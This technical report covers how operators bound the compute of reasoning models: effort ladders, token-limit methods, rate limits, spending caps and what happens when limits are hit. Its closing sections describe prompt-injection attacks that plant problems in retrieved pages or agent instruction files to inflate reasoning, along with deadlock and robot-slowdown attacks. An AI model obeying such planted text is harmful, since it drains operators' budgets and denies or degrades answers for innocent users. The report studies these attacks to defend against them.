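Starting at high effort is better than using the ladder here because it produces fewer wrong answers that the check could miss. The ladder is the cheapest method only if an unnoticed error costs between about $19 and $24. If high effort cost $5 instead of $0.50, that range would widen to about $13 to $195. The ladder is therefore most useful when high effort is expensive compared with the loss from an error.

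Zellinger and Thomson reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They compared a large model with a cascade, in which a smaller model answers first and passes on the questions it is unsure about. Ignoring waiting time, the large model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, a model that was unusually good at judging its own answers. That cascade remained the better choice for errors costing up to $10,000. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated because Llama 3.1 405B also graded the experiment, although it was given the correct answers.

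Because the best method depends so much on the check, a small trial is safer than a general rule. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates the error rates of the model and the check from a sample of labelled tasks and uses them to divide the budget. On new tasks it came within 0.8 points of the best division, while every fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting. He measured success rather than losses from errors, so an operator whose errors have serious consequences would have to add a penalty for wrong answers.

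### Checking a plan during the reasoning

A sufficiently precise check can also determine when a model should stop reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot planning, where a program can test whether each action is possible, follows the stated safety rules and leads to the goal.

Their system pauses the model when it writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" and prompts it to write out its plan so far. If the plan is valid, the system stops the reasoning and returns it. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues. If an action breaks a rule, the system sends the model a message identifying the rule. If the same fault appears at three checks in a row, the system instructs the model to rethink its approach.

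Xu and colleagues tested three models on 500 standard planning problems. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded on 82.8% without help. Stopping at the first valid plan raised this to 88.6% with slightly fewer tokens, and adding corrections raised it to 93.2% with about 20% more. When the system could also restart after a failed plan, for up to three rounds in total, success reached 98.4%. Without restarts, the average response took about as long as it did with no help. The slowest 5% of responses took at least 276 seconds with no help, 357 seconds with help but no restarts, and 288 seconds with restarts.

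The gain from stopping early shows that the model sometimes found a valid plan and then abandoned it. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, rarely found one, and the full method raised its success rate only from 10.4% to 19.6%.

Fast Downward, an older program that searches through possible actions without a language model, solved all 500 problems. An operator whose task is already written in such a precise form should consider a planner like this first. Xu and colleagues intend their method for settings where a program can check a plan but no ready-made planner exists. In one such setting, a simulated household, the full method raised the largest model's success rate from 34% to 61% and used about six times as many tokens.

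The check covers only the rules someone wrote down. If the description of a kitchen omits a child standing by the stove, a dangerous plan can pass. The method also needs access to the model's reasoning while it runs.

### Code and advice

Laddering works well for code because software can run tests before anyone uses the code. The tests don't depend on how the model rates its own work, and running them usually takes little compute. Tests can still miss faults, but developers can add a test for each fault they find.

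Medical advice usually has no equivalent check. If a model has learned an outdated maximum dose, a second model with similar training may accept the same wrong answer. Software could compare a stated dose with a drug reference, but the dose alone would not show that a child needs hospital care. Laddering on advice therefore tends to stop at the first plausible answer, produced at the model's lowest effort. Where no reliable check exists, the operator should use a fixed budget that testing supports and send the most dangerous kinds of question to a person.

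Laddering also gives attackers access to the weakest setting. In Fu and colleagues' tests of harmful goals hidden in long documents, GPT-oss-120b gave far fewer safe responses at low effort than at high effort. With laddering, the model would answer at low effort first, and a check only for complete, well-formed answers would let harmful ones through.

For agents, the check has to come before the action. If the low-effort attempt has already e-mailed a customer's records to a stranger, a retry cannot undo that. Laddering works for such tasks only if the first attempt runs in an isolated copy of the system or the agent's actions wait for approval.

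### When to hand over to a person

A person is worth their cost when they reduce the expected loss by more than they charge. If the system's chance of error is e, the person's is q and the person charges h, the operator should hand over when:

e > q + h/L

If a person charges $20 to handle a query and has a 1% chance of error, and a wrong answer costs $10,000, it is worth handing over any query on which the system's chance of error is above 1.2%. If a wrong answer costs $100, the threshold is 21%. The operator needs to estimate the error rate for each kind of query, because the model's stated confidence may be wrong.

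In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger and Liu (2025) let the smaller models in a cascade decline a question outright instead of always passing it to the largest one. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. Across six benchmarks, cost fell by an average of 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the rate of declined questions rose by 4.1%. An operator who retries questions at increasing effort could likewise skip the high-effort attempt on questions it is unlikely to fix and hand them over early.

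Reviewers' time can cost more than the computation. If the ladder in the worked example handled a million queries, the computation would cost $190,000, and human review of the roughly 65,000 queries sent to people would cost $1.3 million. If nobody is available to review those queries, a strict check can do more harm than good. On SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software tasks, a check by a language model lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because the check rejected correct work and nothing replaced that work.

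Reviewers who see only rejected answers will never find the wrong answers that passed. In the worked ladder, 27 of every 935 answers that users receive are wrong. To measure that rate and notice if it rises, the operator also has to send reviewers a random sample of passed answers.

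## Making a model keep to a token limit

To keep a model within a token budget, an operator can ask for a given length, train the model to aim for one, or have software stop it at the limit. Stricter methods control token use more reliably, but they are more likely to interrupt the reasoning before the model has an answer.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to write the limit into the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tried this with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

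| Model | Reasoning tokens requested | Average used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Asking for a token limit in the prompt shortens a model's reasoning on average but doesn't guarantee that any single answer stays within the limit. Qwen3-8B exceeded the limit on 82.5% of problems when the prompt asked for 256 tokens and on 15.7% when it asked for 1,024. Its reasoning was still 41% shorter with the tightest request than with the loosest, so Verma's conclusion that such a request controls neither length nor cost is slightly too strong.

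When asked to use 256 tokens, the model scored 92.0% but used 433, so the score does not show that 256 tokens are enough. In another of Verma's runs, the same model scored only 8.4% with a hard cap of 256 tokens on the whole response, because the reasoning left no room for an answer. An operator who tests a token limit by requesting it in the prompt and then enforces it as a hard cap could get a very different error rate. GSM8K is also easy for these models, so asking for brevity may reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

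Language models are poor at counting their own tokens. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, and tested several ways of limiting its reasoning on the AIME. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model kept within it in two of five test runs, although the researchers had trained it on such limits. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, with each step meant to be about 100 tokens. The model wrote fewer but longer steps when the limit was low, so the total number of tokens changed little.

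### Effort settings

Effort settings rely on training instead of a stated token limit. In the usual recipe for a reasoning model, as Raschka describes it, a program checks the final answer and its format, and the developer rewards the model for getting them right. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, it doesn't encourage brevity. To make `low` differ from `high`, a developer has to add something that depends on the level, such as a length penalty that is larger at `low`. Commercial providers may do it differently.

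Any such training only changes which text the model is likely to write next. Nothing counts tokens while the model runs, so a difficult question at `low` effort can still produce a long trace. Effort is therefore only a soft limit, as Anthropic's documentation warns.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested a crude two-level version, prompting the model for either short or long reasoning. Prompting for long reasoning raised token count and accuracy, but the model stayed within its limit in only one of the two runs.

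An effort setting can also change more than the length of one trace. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses about the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents, so a limit on a single trace would not bound the total token count. An operator who relies on effort settings should measure the spread of token counts at the chosen setting and add a hard limit above that range.

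### Training a model to aim for a length

A developer can also train a model to follow a length given as a number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on mathematics problems that each ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." They drew the requested lengths at random from 100 to 4,000. The reward for each response was:

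reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.7, and one that misses by 3,333 earns nothing. Writing 500 tokens past the target lowers the reward by 0.15, so overrunning still raises the expected reward if the extra tokens increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. The reward also penalises stopping early, so this version, L1-Exact, sets a soft minimum length as well as a soft maximum.

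On mathematics problems, the average response length was within about 3% of the requested length, but responses that were too long and too short partly cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%. If the errors were normally distributed around the target, an operator who wanted 99% of responses to stay under 2,048 tokens would have to request about 1,430. Control was weaker on subjects not covered in the training, with root-mean-square errors of 31% on general reasoning questions and 43% on general knowledge.

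More training reduced the length error on mathematics to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the larger budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that a model that keeps more strictly to its target is less able to write longer answers to hard problems.

L1-Exact scored only about 1% lower on average than the same model trained without length control, but the gap was larger on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, L1-Exact scored 24.8%, the model without length control scored 32.1%, and the original model, which could write up to 24,000 tokens, scored 40.2%. The exam has 30 problems, so the gap between L1-Exact and the model without length control is only about two problems.

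A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A correct answer earns half the reward if it is exactly at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model without length control and often used as little as half the tokens of L1-Exact. However, a wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the reward does little to keep the model within the limit on problems it is likely to fail.

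When a model trained to control its response length fails, it typically gives a wrong answer that looks finished. In one example, L1 had 512 tokens for a problem whose answer is 540. It added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it added correctly and solved the problem. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones, so a short target probably removes some of the checks that catch such errors.

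### Marking how much of the budget is left

L1 gets its target once, at the start. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that a model also needs reminders as it writes. Their software inserts a special token into the reasoning at each eighth of the budget to show how much is left. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a reminder comes every 500. Because the reminders mark fractions of the budget, the model has to learn only eight of them, whatever the budget's size.

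The researchers first trained the model on about 41,000 worked solutions with the reminders already in place, and then with a reward made up of three parts:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.15 × right format + 0.15 × length score

length score = max(1 − γ × ((budget − length)/budget)², 0)

Here γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. A response 25% under budget keeps 94% of its length score, while one 25% over loses all of it. But the budget is still a soft limit, because the length score is worth only 0.15 in total. Exceeding the budget improves the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 21 percentage points.

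The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Budget (tokens) | Finished within budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 87.4% |

The middle column rises partly because few of these problems need 10,000 tokens even without a limit, so not all of the rise reflects better compliance with the limit. With a 2,000-token limit, the model ran over on 101 of the 500 problems. The test software cut off the reasoning at the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so the accuracy figures include those problems and measure the trained model combined with a hard cutoff.

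Across budgets, the method scored 4.2% higher on average than the original model on MATH-500 and another competition set. On the AIME, the two scored about the same, 28.90% and 28.88% at 10,000 tokens.

Adherence and accuracy also traded off against each other during training. Just before the last stage, when the model had been practising on 2,000-token budgets, it finished within that budget on 86.8% of problems, and its accuracy at 10,000 tokens was 85.2%. The last stage, which mixed all the budgets, raised accuracy at 10,000 tokens to 87.4% but lowered adherence at 2,000 tokens to 79.8%.

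### Budget forcing

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, uses software to enforce the token limit. The software counts the reasoning tokens as the model writes them and does nothing if the model finishes early. If the count reaches the maximum, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model continues from that text and gives its best answer so far.

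The same software can impose a minimum. When the model is about to end its reasoning too soon, the software blocks the end marker and can add "Wait" to the trace, which often leads the model to recheck its work. In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model counted again and found three.

Budget forcing keeps every run within the maximum by cutting off the model's reasoning at the limit, so some answers are based on unfinished reasoning. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model under budget forcing. That comparison favours L1, since Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the version trained to write up to 24,000 tokens, which the limit would have interrupted more often than a version trained on shorter responses.

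*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a gentler method, which makes the end marker more likely once the model has used about 95% of its budget and forces it only at the limit. This gives the model a chance to finish before it is cut off. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the end marker would become more likely at about 1,900.

Budget forcing also works well as a backup to softer methods, such as stating a token limit in the prompt. In the *s1* tests, combining the two raised adherence from two runs in five to all five, and the best accuracy stayed at 40.0%. An operator could similarly ask a trained model for 1,400 tokens and force a stop at 2,000, so most responses would finish without interruption.

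Prolonging the reasoning brings smaller and less certain gains. On the AIME, s1-32B solved 15 of 30 problems without intervention, 16 when the software blocked the end marker twice and added "Wait" each time, and 17 with more repetitions. Accuracy levelled off at about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into a loop. On MATH-500, adding "Wait" twice did not change accuracy, but blocking the marker twice without adding any word lowered it from 93.0% to 90.2%.

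The choice of word does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token learned in training. Where "Wait" already improved accuracy, the learned token improved it more, but where "Wait" did not help, the learned token brought no statistically significant gain.

An operator who needs a minimum number of tokens can keep inserting "Wait" until the count reaches an exact number, as in one of the procedures in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025). This guarantees the token count, though some of the tokens may be repetition. The operator must also be able to control the text as the model generates it, which is possible with an open model but generally not for customers of a service that hides its reasoning.

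Another way to enforce a maximum is to discard any response that is too long and try again, but the discarded tries can use far more compute than the budget allows. To get s1-32B to answer AIME problems in under 3,500 reasoning tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 tries per problem. Even if the software had stopped each failed try at 3,500 tokens, each problem would have taken about 2.3 million tokens on average.

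### A ledger for several calls

To limit a task that takes many calls, the harness can keep a ledger of everything the model reads and writes. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, describe a system that generates several candidate answers and then spends what is left on having the model compare them in pairs. Before each call, it checks that:

tokens spent so far + tokens in the next prompt + cap on the next output ≤ budget

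If the sum exceeds the budget, the harness doesn't make the call. The output can't exceed its cap, so the total stays within the budget. After each call, the ledger records the tokens actually used, so any reserved tokens the model didn't use become available again.

Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, the system has spent 2,600, the prompt is 200 tokens long and the output cap is 1,024. The call could bring the total to at most 3,824, so it goes ahead. If the model writes 500 tokens, the total is 3,300. Another such call could bring it to 4,524, so the harness blocks the call, even though a second 500-token answer would have fitted. A comparison of two answers can still go ahead, because its output cap is only 4 tokens.

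These small calls let the system use almost all of its token budget. With Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 4,000 tokens, it used 3,947 on average and scored 60.5% across four benchmarks. Majority voting under the same limit scored 57.7%, and a single answer, averaging 846 tokens, scored 53.8%. The hard limit did little harm here because each candidate was short, but a reasoning model that needs 5,000 tokens per candidate could not finish one within it.

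At a limit of 8,000 tokens, comparisons took 5,924 of the 7,911 tokens used. Nearly all of those 5,924 were input tokens, since each verdict was at most 4 tokens long.

The guarantee also requires the provider to enforce the cap on each call, which did not happen in Liu and colleagues' early tests of coding agents. The harness must count tokens from retries and failed calls against the same budget. If calls run in parallel, it must also reserve the most tokens each call could use when that call starts. Otherwise, with 3,000 tokens left, two calls that could each use 2,000 would both pass the check.

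### Reserving tokens for the final answer

Chang and colleagues keep the output caps fixed and reserve no tokens for a final answer. Their system rarely needs a reserve because each candidate is already a complete answer, and the harness can return the most common one when the budget runs out. An agent that is still investigating has no complete answer to return, so its harness has to reserve enough tokens for one last call to read the history and then write an answer.

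The check can be extended to cover this. Let B be the budget, C the tokens spent so far, p the length of the next prompt, L the cap on the next output, r the longest result a tool can return, and A the allowance for the final answer. After the next call, the history could be p + L + r tokens long, and the final call would have to read all of it. The harness therefore needs:

C + (p + L) + (p + L + r) + A ≤ B, which gives L ≤ (B − C − r − A)/2 − p

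The division by two accounts for the agent using tokens on the same text twice, once in this call and again when it rereads the text in the final call.

Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens, with an opening prompt of 500, tool results of 200 and 800 tokens reserved for the answer. The operator normally caps each working call at 1,500 output tokens.

| Call | Spent before | Reads | Output cap | Writes | Spent after |
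|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 600 | 1,100 |
| Work 2 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Work 3 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Final answer | 6,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 10,000 |

Before the third call, the formula gives (10,000 − 3,000 − 200 − 800)/2 − 2,100 = 900, so the harness lowers the cap from 1,500 to 900. The agent uses all 900 tokens, and the final answer still fits exactly. If the agent had instead used the full 1,500, the ledger would have been at 6,600 with a history of 3,800 tokens. Reading that history would have brought the total to 10,400 before the agent started its answer.

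In this example, 2,900 of the 10,000 tokens are output. On Claude Opus 5.5, an output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token, so input makes up 71% of the tokens but only 33% of the cost. An operator whose limit is financial should track the budget in dollars instead of tokens.

The size of the reserve depends on the task. The 50 tokens reserved in the BudgetThinker tests are enough for a numerical answer, but one of the mathematics answers in *s1* ran to 754 tokens after the reasoning ended. Medical advice with its warnings may need as much. The operator can measure the length of complete replies in testing and reserve enough tokens to fit 99% of them. If reasoning stays on during the final call, the reserve must also cover the reasoning tokens.

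The instruction for the final call should also require the model to list what it has not finished. Otherwise, an agent that ran out of budget before checking a drug interaction may recommend the drug as confidently as if it had checked.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the prompt | Nothing for a single answer; shifts the average | Any model | Overruns tight limits and stops short of loose ones |
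| Effort setting | Nothing for a single answer; shifts the average | A model that offers levels | Length varies with the question and the model version |
| Trained length control (L1) | Average length close to the request on familiar tasks | Ability to train the model | Finished-looking answer with a mistake left unchecked |
| Reminders of the remaining budget (BudgetThinker) | Most responses finish in time, fewer at tight budgets | Ability to train the model and insert tokens as it writes | Overruns on hard problems |
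| Budget forcing, maximum | Reasoning never exceeds the limit | Control over text generation | Answer based on unfinished reasoning |
| Budget forcing, minimum | Reasoning reaches the set length | Control over text generation | Repetition or loops |
| Ledger with a cap on every call | The whole task stays within the budget | Control of the harness and a cap the provider enforces | No tokens left for the answer, unless the harness reserves them |

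## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

Services also limit how much a customer can use across many queries, so whether a query hits a limit depends on earlier traffic as well as the query itself. A hospital assistant might answer a drug-dose question at full effort at 9 a.m., then refuse it or pass it to a weaker model at noon. A test that sends one question at a time will not reveal this.

### Requests and tokens per minute

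Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits per minute on requests, input tokens and output tokens. In the Start tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. Input tokens read from the cache do not count toward the input limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits per minute and per day, and whichever one the customer reaches first applies. Both companies set their limits for a whole organisation, so one heavy user can exhaust everyone's allowance unless the operator also limits each user.

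When applying rate limits, Anthropic counts only the output tokens a model writes, so a high cap on response length uses up none of the allowance. OpenAI counts the cap or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger. Under OpenAI's method, a customer with a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute and a cap of 25,000 per response can make only six requests a minute, even if most responses use 2,000. OpenAI advises customers to set the cap close to the expected length. With a reasoning model, that lets more requests through but cuts off more responses to hard requests.

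### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, an algorithm that treats the allowance as a bucket that refills at a constant rate. If the bucket holds enough for a request, the service deducts that amount and runs the request. Otherwise it refuses. The level before each request is:

level = min(capacity, level after the last request + refill rate × seconds since then)

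Suppose the bucket holds 100,000 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second, and a client sends a 40,000-token request every 20 seconds.

| Time | Level before | Decision | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100,000 | Accept | 60,000 |
| 20 s | 80,000 | Accept | 40,000 |
| 40 s | 60,000 | Accept | 20,000 |
| 60 s | 40,000 | Accept | 0 |
| 80 s | 20,000 | Refuse | 20,000 |
| 100 s | 40,000 | Accept | 0 |

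The client needs 2,000 tokens a second, twice the rate at which the bucket refills. The full bucket covers the difference for the first minute, and after that the service rejects every other request. An operator whose load test lasted only a minute would see no failures.

At the same average rate, a limit that allows smaller bursts is stricter. Anthropic notes that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so requests sent in a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is below 60.

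Retrying too soon uses up more of the rate limit, because failed requests count towards it. OpenAI tells clients to wait at least as long as the error message specifies, add a small random delay and cap the number of attempts. Nested retry loops can also multiply requests. If a software library tries each request three times and the application calls the library three times, one question produces nine requests.

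### Quotas and spending caps

A rate limit controls the speed of spending but not the total. At the Start tier's full rate, Opus 5.5 costs $8 a minute for fresh input and another $8 for output. At that rate, the tier's $500 monthly spending cap would last about 31 minutes. Anthropic then pauses access until the first day of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner. The monthly caps for the Build and Scale tiers are $1,000 and $200,000.

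Software can easily treat a reached spending cap as a brief overload. Anthropic returns error code 429 both for a rate limit and for its monthly cap, though only the rate-limit error can include a time to retry. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, a 429 from its API can mean a rate limit, an empty prepaid balance or a spending limit. A program that retries after every 429 could keep failing for weeks. It should read the detailed error and alert a person when waiting will not help.

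Customers' own finance departments set many of the caps. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has dropped by more than 90% since 2023, but spending has still risen. An Uber executive said the company had used up its annual budget for AI agents by March, according to Hindustan Times' *Corporate America Is Starting to Ration AI as Cost Skyrockets*. Mint's *How rising AI costs are reshaping business decisions* reports that Uber then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI tool, and that Tesla set a cap of $200 a week. Other companies allow between $250 and about $2,000 a month, and some have made a cheaper model the default, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*.

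Ignoring input costs, a $200 spending cap covers 10 million output tokens on Opus 5.5, so in practice it covers fewer. Companies set such caps to control their spending rather than by looking at how accuracy changes with the compute budget. An engineer who uses up a weekly allowance on Thursday must do Friday's security review, however important it is, with a cheaper model or without one.

Whether a quota discourages high effort also depends on whether it counts prompts or computation. In May, Google replaced Gemini's daily limit on prompts with one based on computation, according to Mint. Higher effort uses up a computation limit faster, leaving less for later questions, but makes no difference to a limit on prompts.

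### Limits on a whole agent run

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers, can limit both the number of model calls in an agent's session and their total cost. The example in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* allows 25 calls and $5. LiteLLM checks the total before each call but adds the call's cost afterwards, so an agent that has spent $4.90 can still make a $0.60 call and finish at $5.50. The counters expire after an hour by default, so operators with longer runs should check that the agent does not get a fresh allowance partway through.

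Stopping an agent partway through a task can be dangerous. For example, an agent replacing a firewall's rules might reach its limit after deleting the old rules but before adding the new ones. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* offers a warning threshold below the hard limit. An operator can use such a warning to make the agent finish or undo its current change before the gateway cuts it off.

### Two agents, one balance

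Suppose two agents share a balance of $10, and each is about to make a call that could cost $7. Both check the balance, see $10 and start. If both calls cost the full $7, the agents spend $14. With ten agents, the total could reach $70.

As with parallel calls on a single task, the service has to reserve each call's maximum cost before the call starts. The first agent's reservation takes $7, leaving $3, so the second agent has to wait or accept a lower cap. The service must check the balance and deduct the reservation in one step, or both agents could pass the check before either deduction.

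*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets. It also compares two designs for tracking spending, using three agents running in parallel. The faulty design records spending only after each call, while the corrected one uses a lock when reserving budget.

Commercial products do not always reserve budget before a request runs. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit, because its gateway records each cost only after the request finishes. Microsoft explains that, for agents running as separate processes, a strict check has to consult a shared record over the network before every call, while the faster default reads a local copy and corrects the shared total afterwards. A small overspend may be acceptable in exchange for speed when only money is at stake. But late accounting is a poor choice if the limit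 is meant to stop an agent from acting, because, as *Agent libOS* (2026) points out, it cannot undo an action that has already affected the outside world.

An operator can also divide the balance in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its own budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. Dividing the balance can also leave one agent with money it does not need while another runs out.

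### What happens when the limit is reached

| Response | Can the user tell? | What follows in a safety-relevant task |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Yes, if the message is clear | The service gives no wrong answer, but the user needs help elsewhere |
| Queue | Usually, from the wait | The answer keeps its quality but may arrive too late |
| Truncate | Only if the reply is blank or visibly breaks off | The reply may lack a warning or rest on unfinished reasoning |
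| Lower the effort | Only if the service discloses it | The model makes more errors and an agent skips more checks |
| Switch to a cheaper model | Only if the service discloses it | The error rates are those of a model the operator may not have tested |
| Hand over to a person | Usually | The user gets a better answer if someone is free, but a surge can overwhelm the staff |

Queueing helps only if the overload is brief. In the token-bucket example, the client sends one request every 20 seconds, but the bucket refills only fast enough to allow one every 40. After an hour, about 90 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour. OpenAI offers a separate queue for work that needs no immediate response, which suits an overnight review of patient records but not a question from a worried parent.

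Truncated replies are often blank. In one experiment in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 42 of a reasoning model's 234 first attempts (17.9%) were empty. Rerunning the questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 8,192 on a second try, reduced the losses to between 1.8% and 5.4%.

If a service has to cut costs, turning reasoning off can be better than truncating it. Nie and colleagues found this with Qwen3-8B, and *Broken Chains* (2026) reports the same for DeepSeek-V3.2. At half the usual token budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 17% of the time with truncated reasoning and 53% with none. Grok still scored 80% to 90% with 30% of its budget, so the better choice depends on the model.

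### Refusing, answering badly and answering late

Suppose a service reaches its limit with 200 questions from parents about medicine doses still to answer, and its low-effort setting gives a dangerous answer to 5% of them. If it switches to low effort without telling anyone, 10 parents get a dangerous answer that looks like any other. If it refuses to answer, some parents will call a pharmacist and others will guess. Refusing is safer as long as fewer than 10 of the guesses are dangerous, which is likely where a pharmacist is easy to reach and less likely at night in a remote village.

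Labelling the weaker answer is a compromise. If half the parents respond to the label by checking with a pharmacist who catches every error, 5 dangerous doses remain instead of 10. A service that refuses to answer can still send a stored message with the number of a poison helpline, even when the balance is zero, because the message uses no tokens.

The same reasoning applies to a model that checks other systems. If a model that screens an agent's actions hits its rate limit, the agent should wait. Treating a missing verdict as approval would let an attacker disable the check by flooding it with requests.

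Waiting for a model's answer is dangerous when the situation can change before the answer arrives. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which text placed in a robot's surroundings makes the model that steers the robot reason for longer. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres during a ten-second delay. The robot needs a simpler controller that can stop it without waiting for the model.

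Under a deadline, a system must also divide its time between checking facts and reasoning. If it has ten seconds and makes three one-second lookups, a model that writes 100 tokens a second has time for only 700 tokens. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *BAR Conjecture*, argue that beyond some level of difficulty, no system can meet a fixed deadline and also do all the fact-checking and reasoning a task needs. Their argument concerns the worst case and includes no measurements. For a possible stroke, the service should immediately display a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, then let the model work on the details.

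### Attacks that make a model reason for too long

Some attackers try to use up a service's budget. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, calls the general problem unbounded consumption. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers floods of requests, queries designed to use unusually large amounts of compute, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays by use. The problem rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks to sixth in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

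Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, showed that an attacker can increase a model's token use without sending it any requests. They planted unrelated problems in material that an application retrieves, such as a web page. When an ordinary user asked a question, the model solved the planted problem in its hidden reasoning and then answered normally. The average number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 rose from 570 to 7,150 on one set of factual questions, and from 160 to 7,440 on another, a 46-fold increase.

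Across nine models, accuracy on those factual questions fell by only about one point on average. On murder mysteries that required reasoning over a long story, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, with an average drop of 5.6 points across all nine. With about 50 mysteries per model, no single result is conclusive, but the pattern suggests that the attack can also make answers to difficult questions less accurate.

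Attacks that inflate reasoning also worked on coding agents. Problems planted in the agents' instruction files raised reasoning tokens by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17.) All the agents' code still passed its tests, so a user who checked only the result would have noticed nothing. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

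A model can also reason for too long without any attacker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that kept reasoning on some prompts until the testers imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. An unusually long trace is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that an attack occurred.

### Defences and what they cost

A strict cap on reasoning tokens limits the bill, but it can let an attacker stop users from getting a good answer. Based on o1's figures for the first set of questions, a cap of 4,000 tokens would limit an attacked query to at most 7 times the usual number of reasoning tokens, instead of about 13 times. But the average attacked response needs 7,150 tokens, so the cap would probably cut many of them off before the model answered. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may pay for incomplete or empty responses. If the software forces an answer at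 the cap, the model may have used its reasoning on the planted problem instead of the user's question.

Raising the cap does not always help. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack designed to keep a model reasoning until it reaches whatever limit the operator has set.

A spending cap can spread the damage from an attack to every user. At Opus 5.5's price, the 160 reasoning tokens in a normal query cost about $0.003, and the 7,440 in an attacked query cost about $0.15. If these were the only charges, a $500 monthly cap would cover about 156,000 normal queries but only about 3,400 attacked ones. The service would then stop for everyone, including people who never used the poisoned page. Per-user limits do not prevent this, because the requests come from many innocent users.

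Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial and open detectors for planted instructions flagged none of their attacks. Having another model filter or paraphrase the retrieved text often reduced the extra reasoning, but accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to between 0% and 50%. These figures are shaky because every accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very few questions, and because the undefended model scored 100% under attack. The drop is still a reason for an operator to measure accuracy on ordinary documents before adding a filter.

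The researchers also suggest choosing the effort level from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an outsider could have altered. An operator can add a limit based on the normal token count for that kind of question. When a response exceeds the limit, the software can discard the retrieved page, retry once without it, and tell the user that a source is missing.

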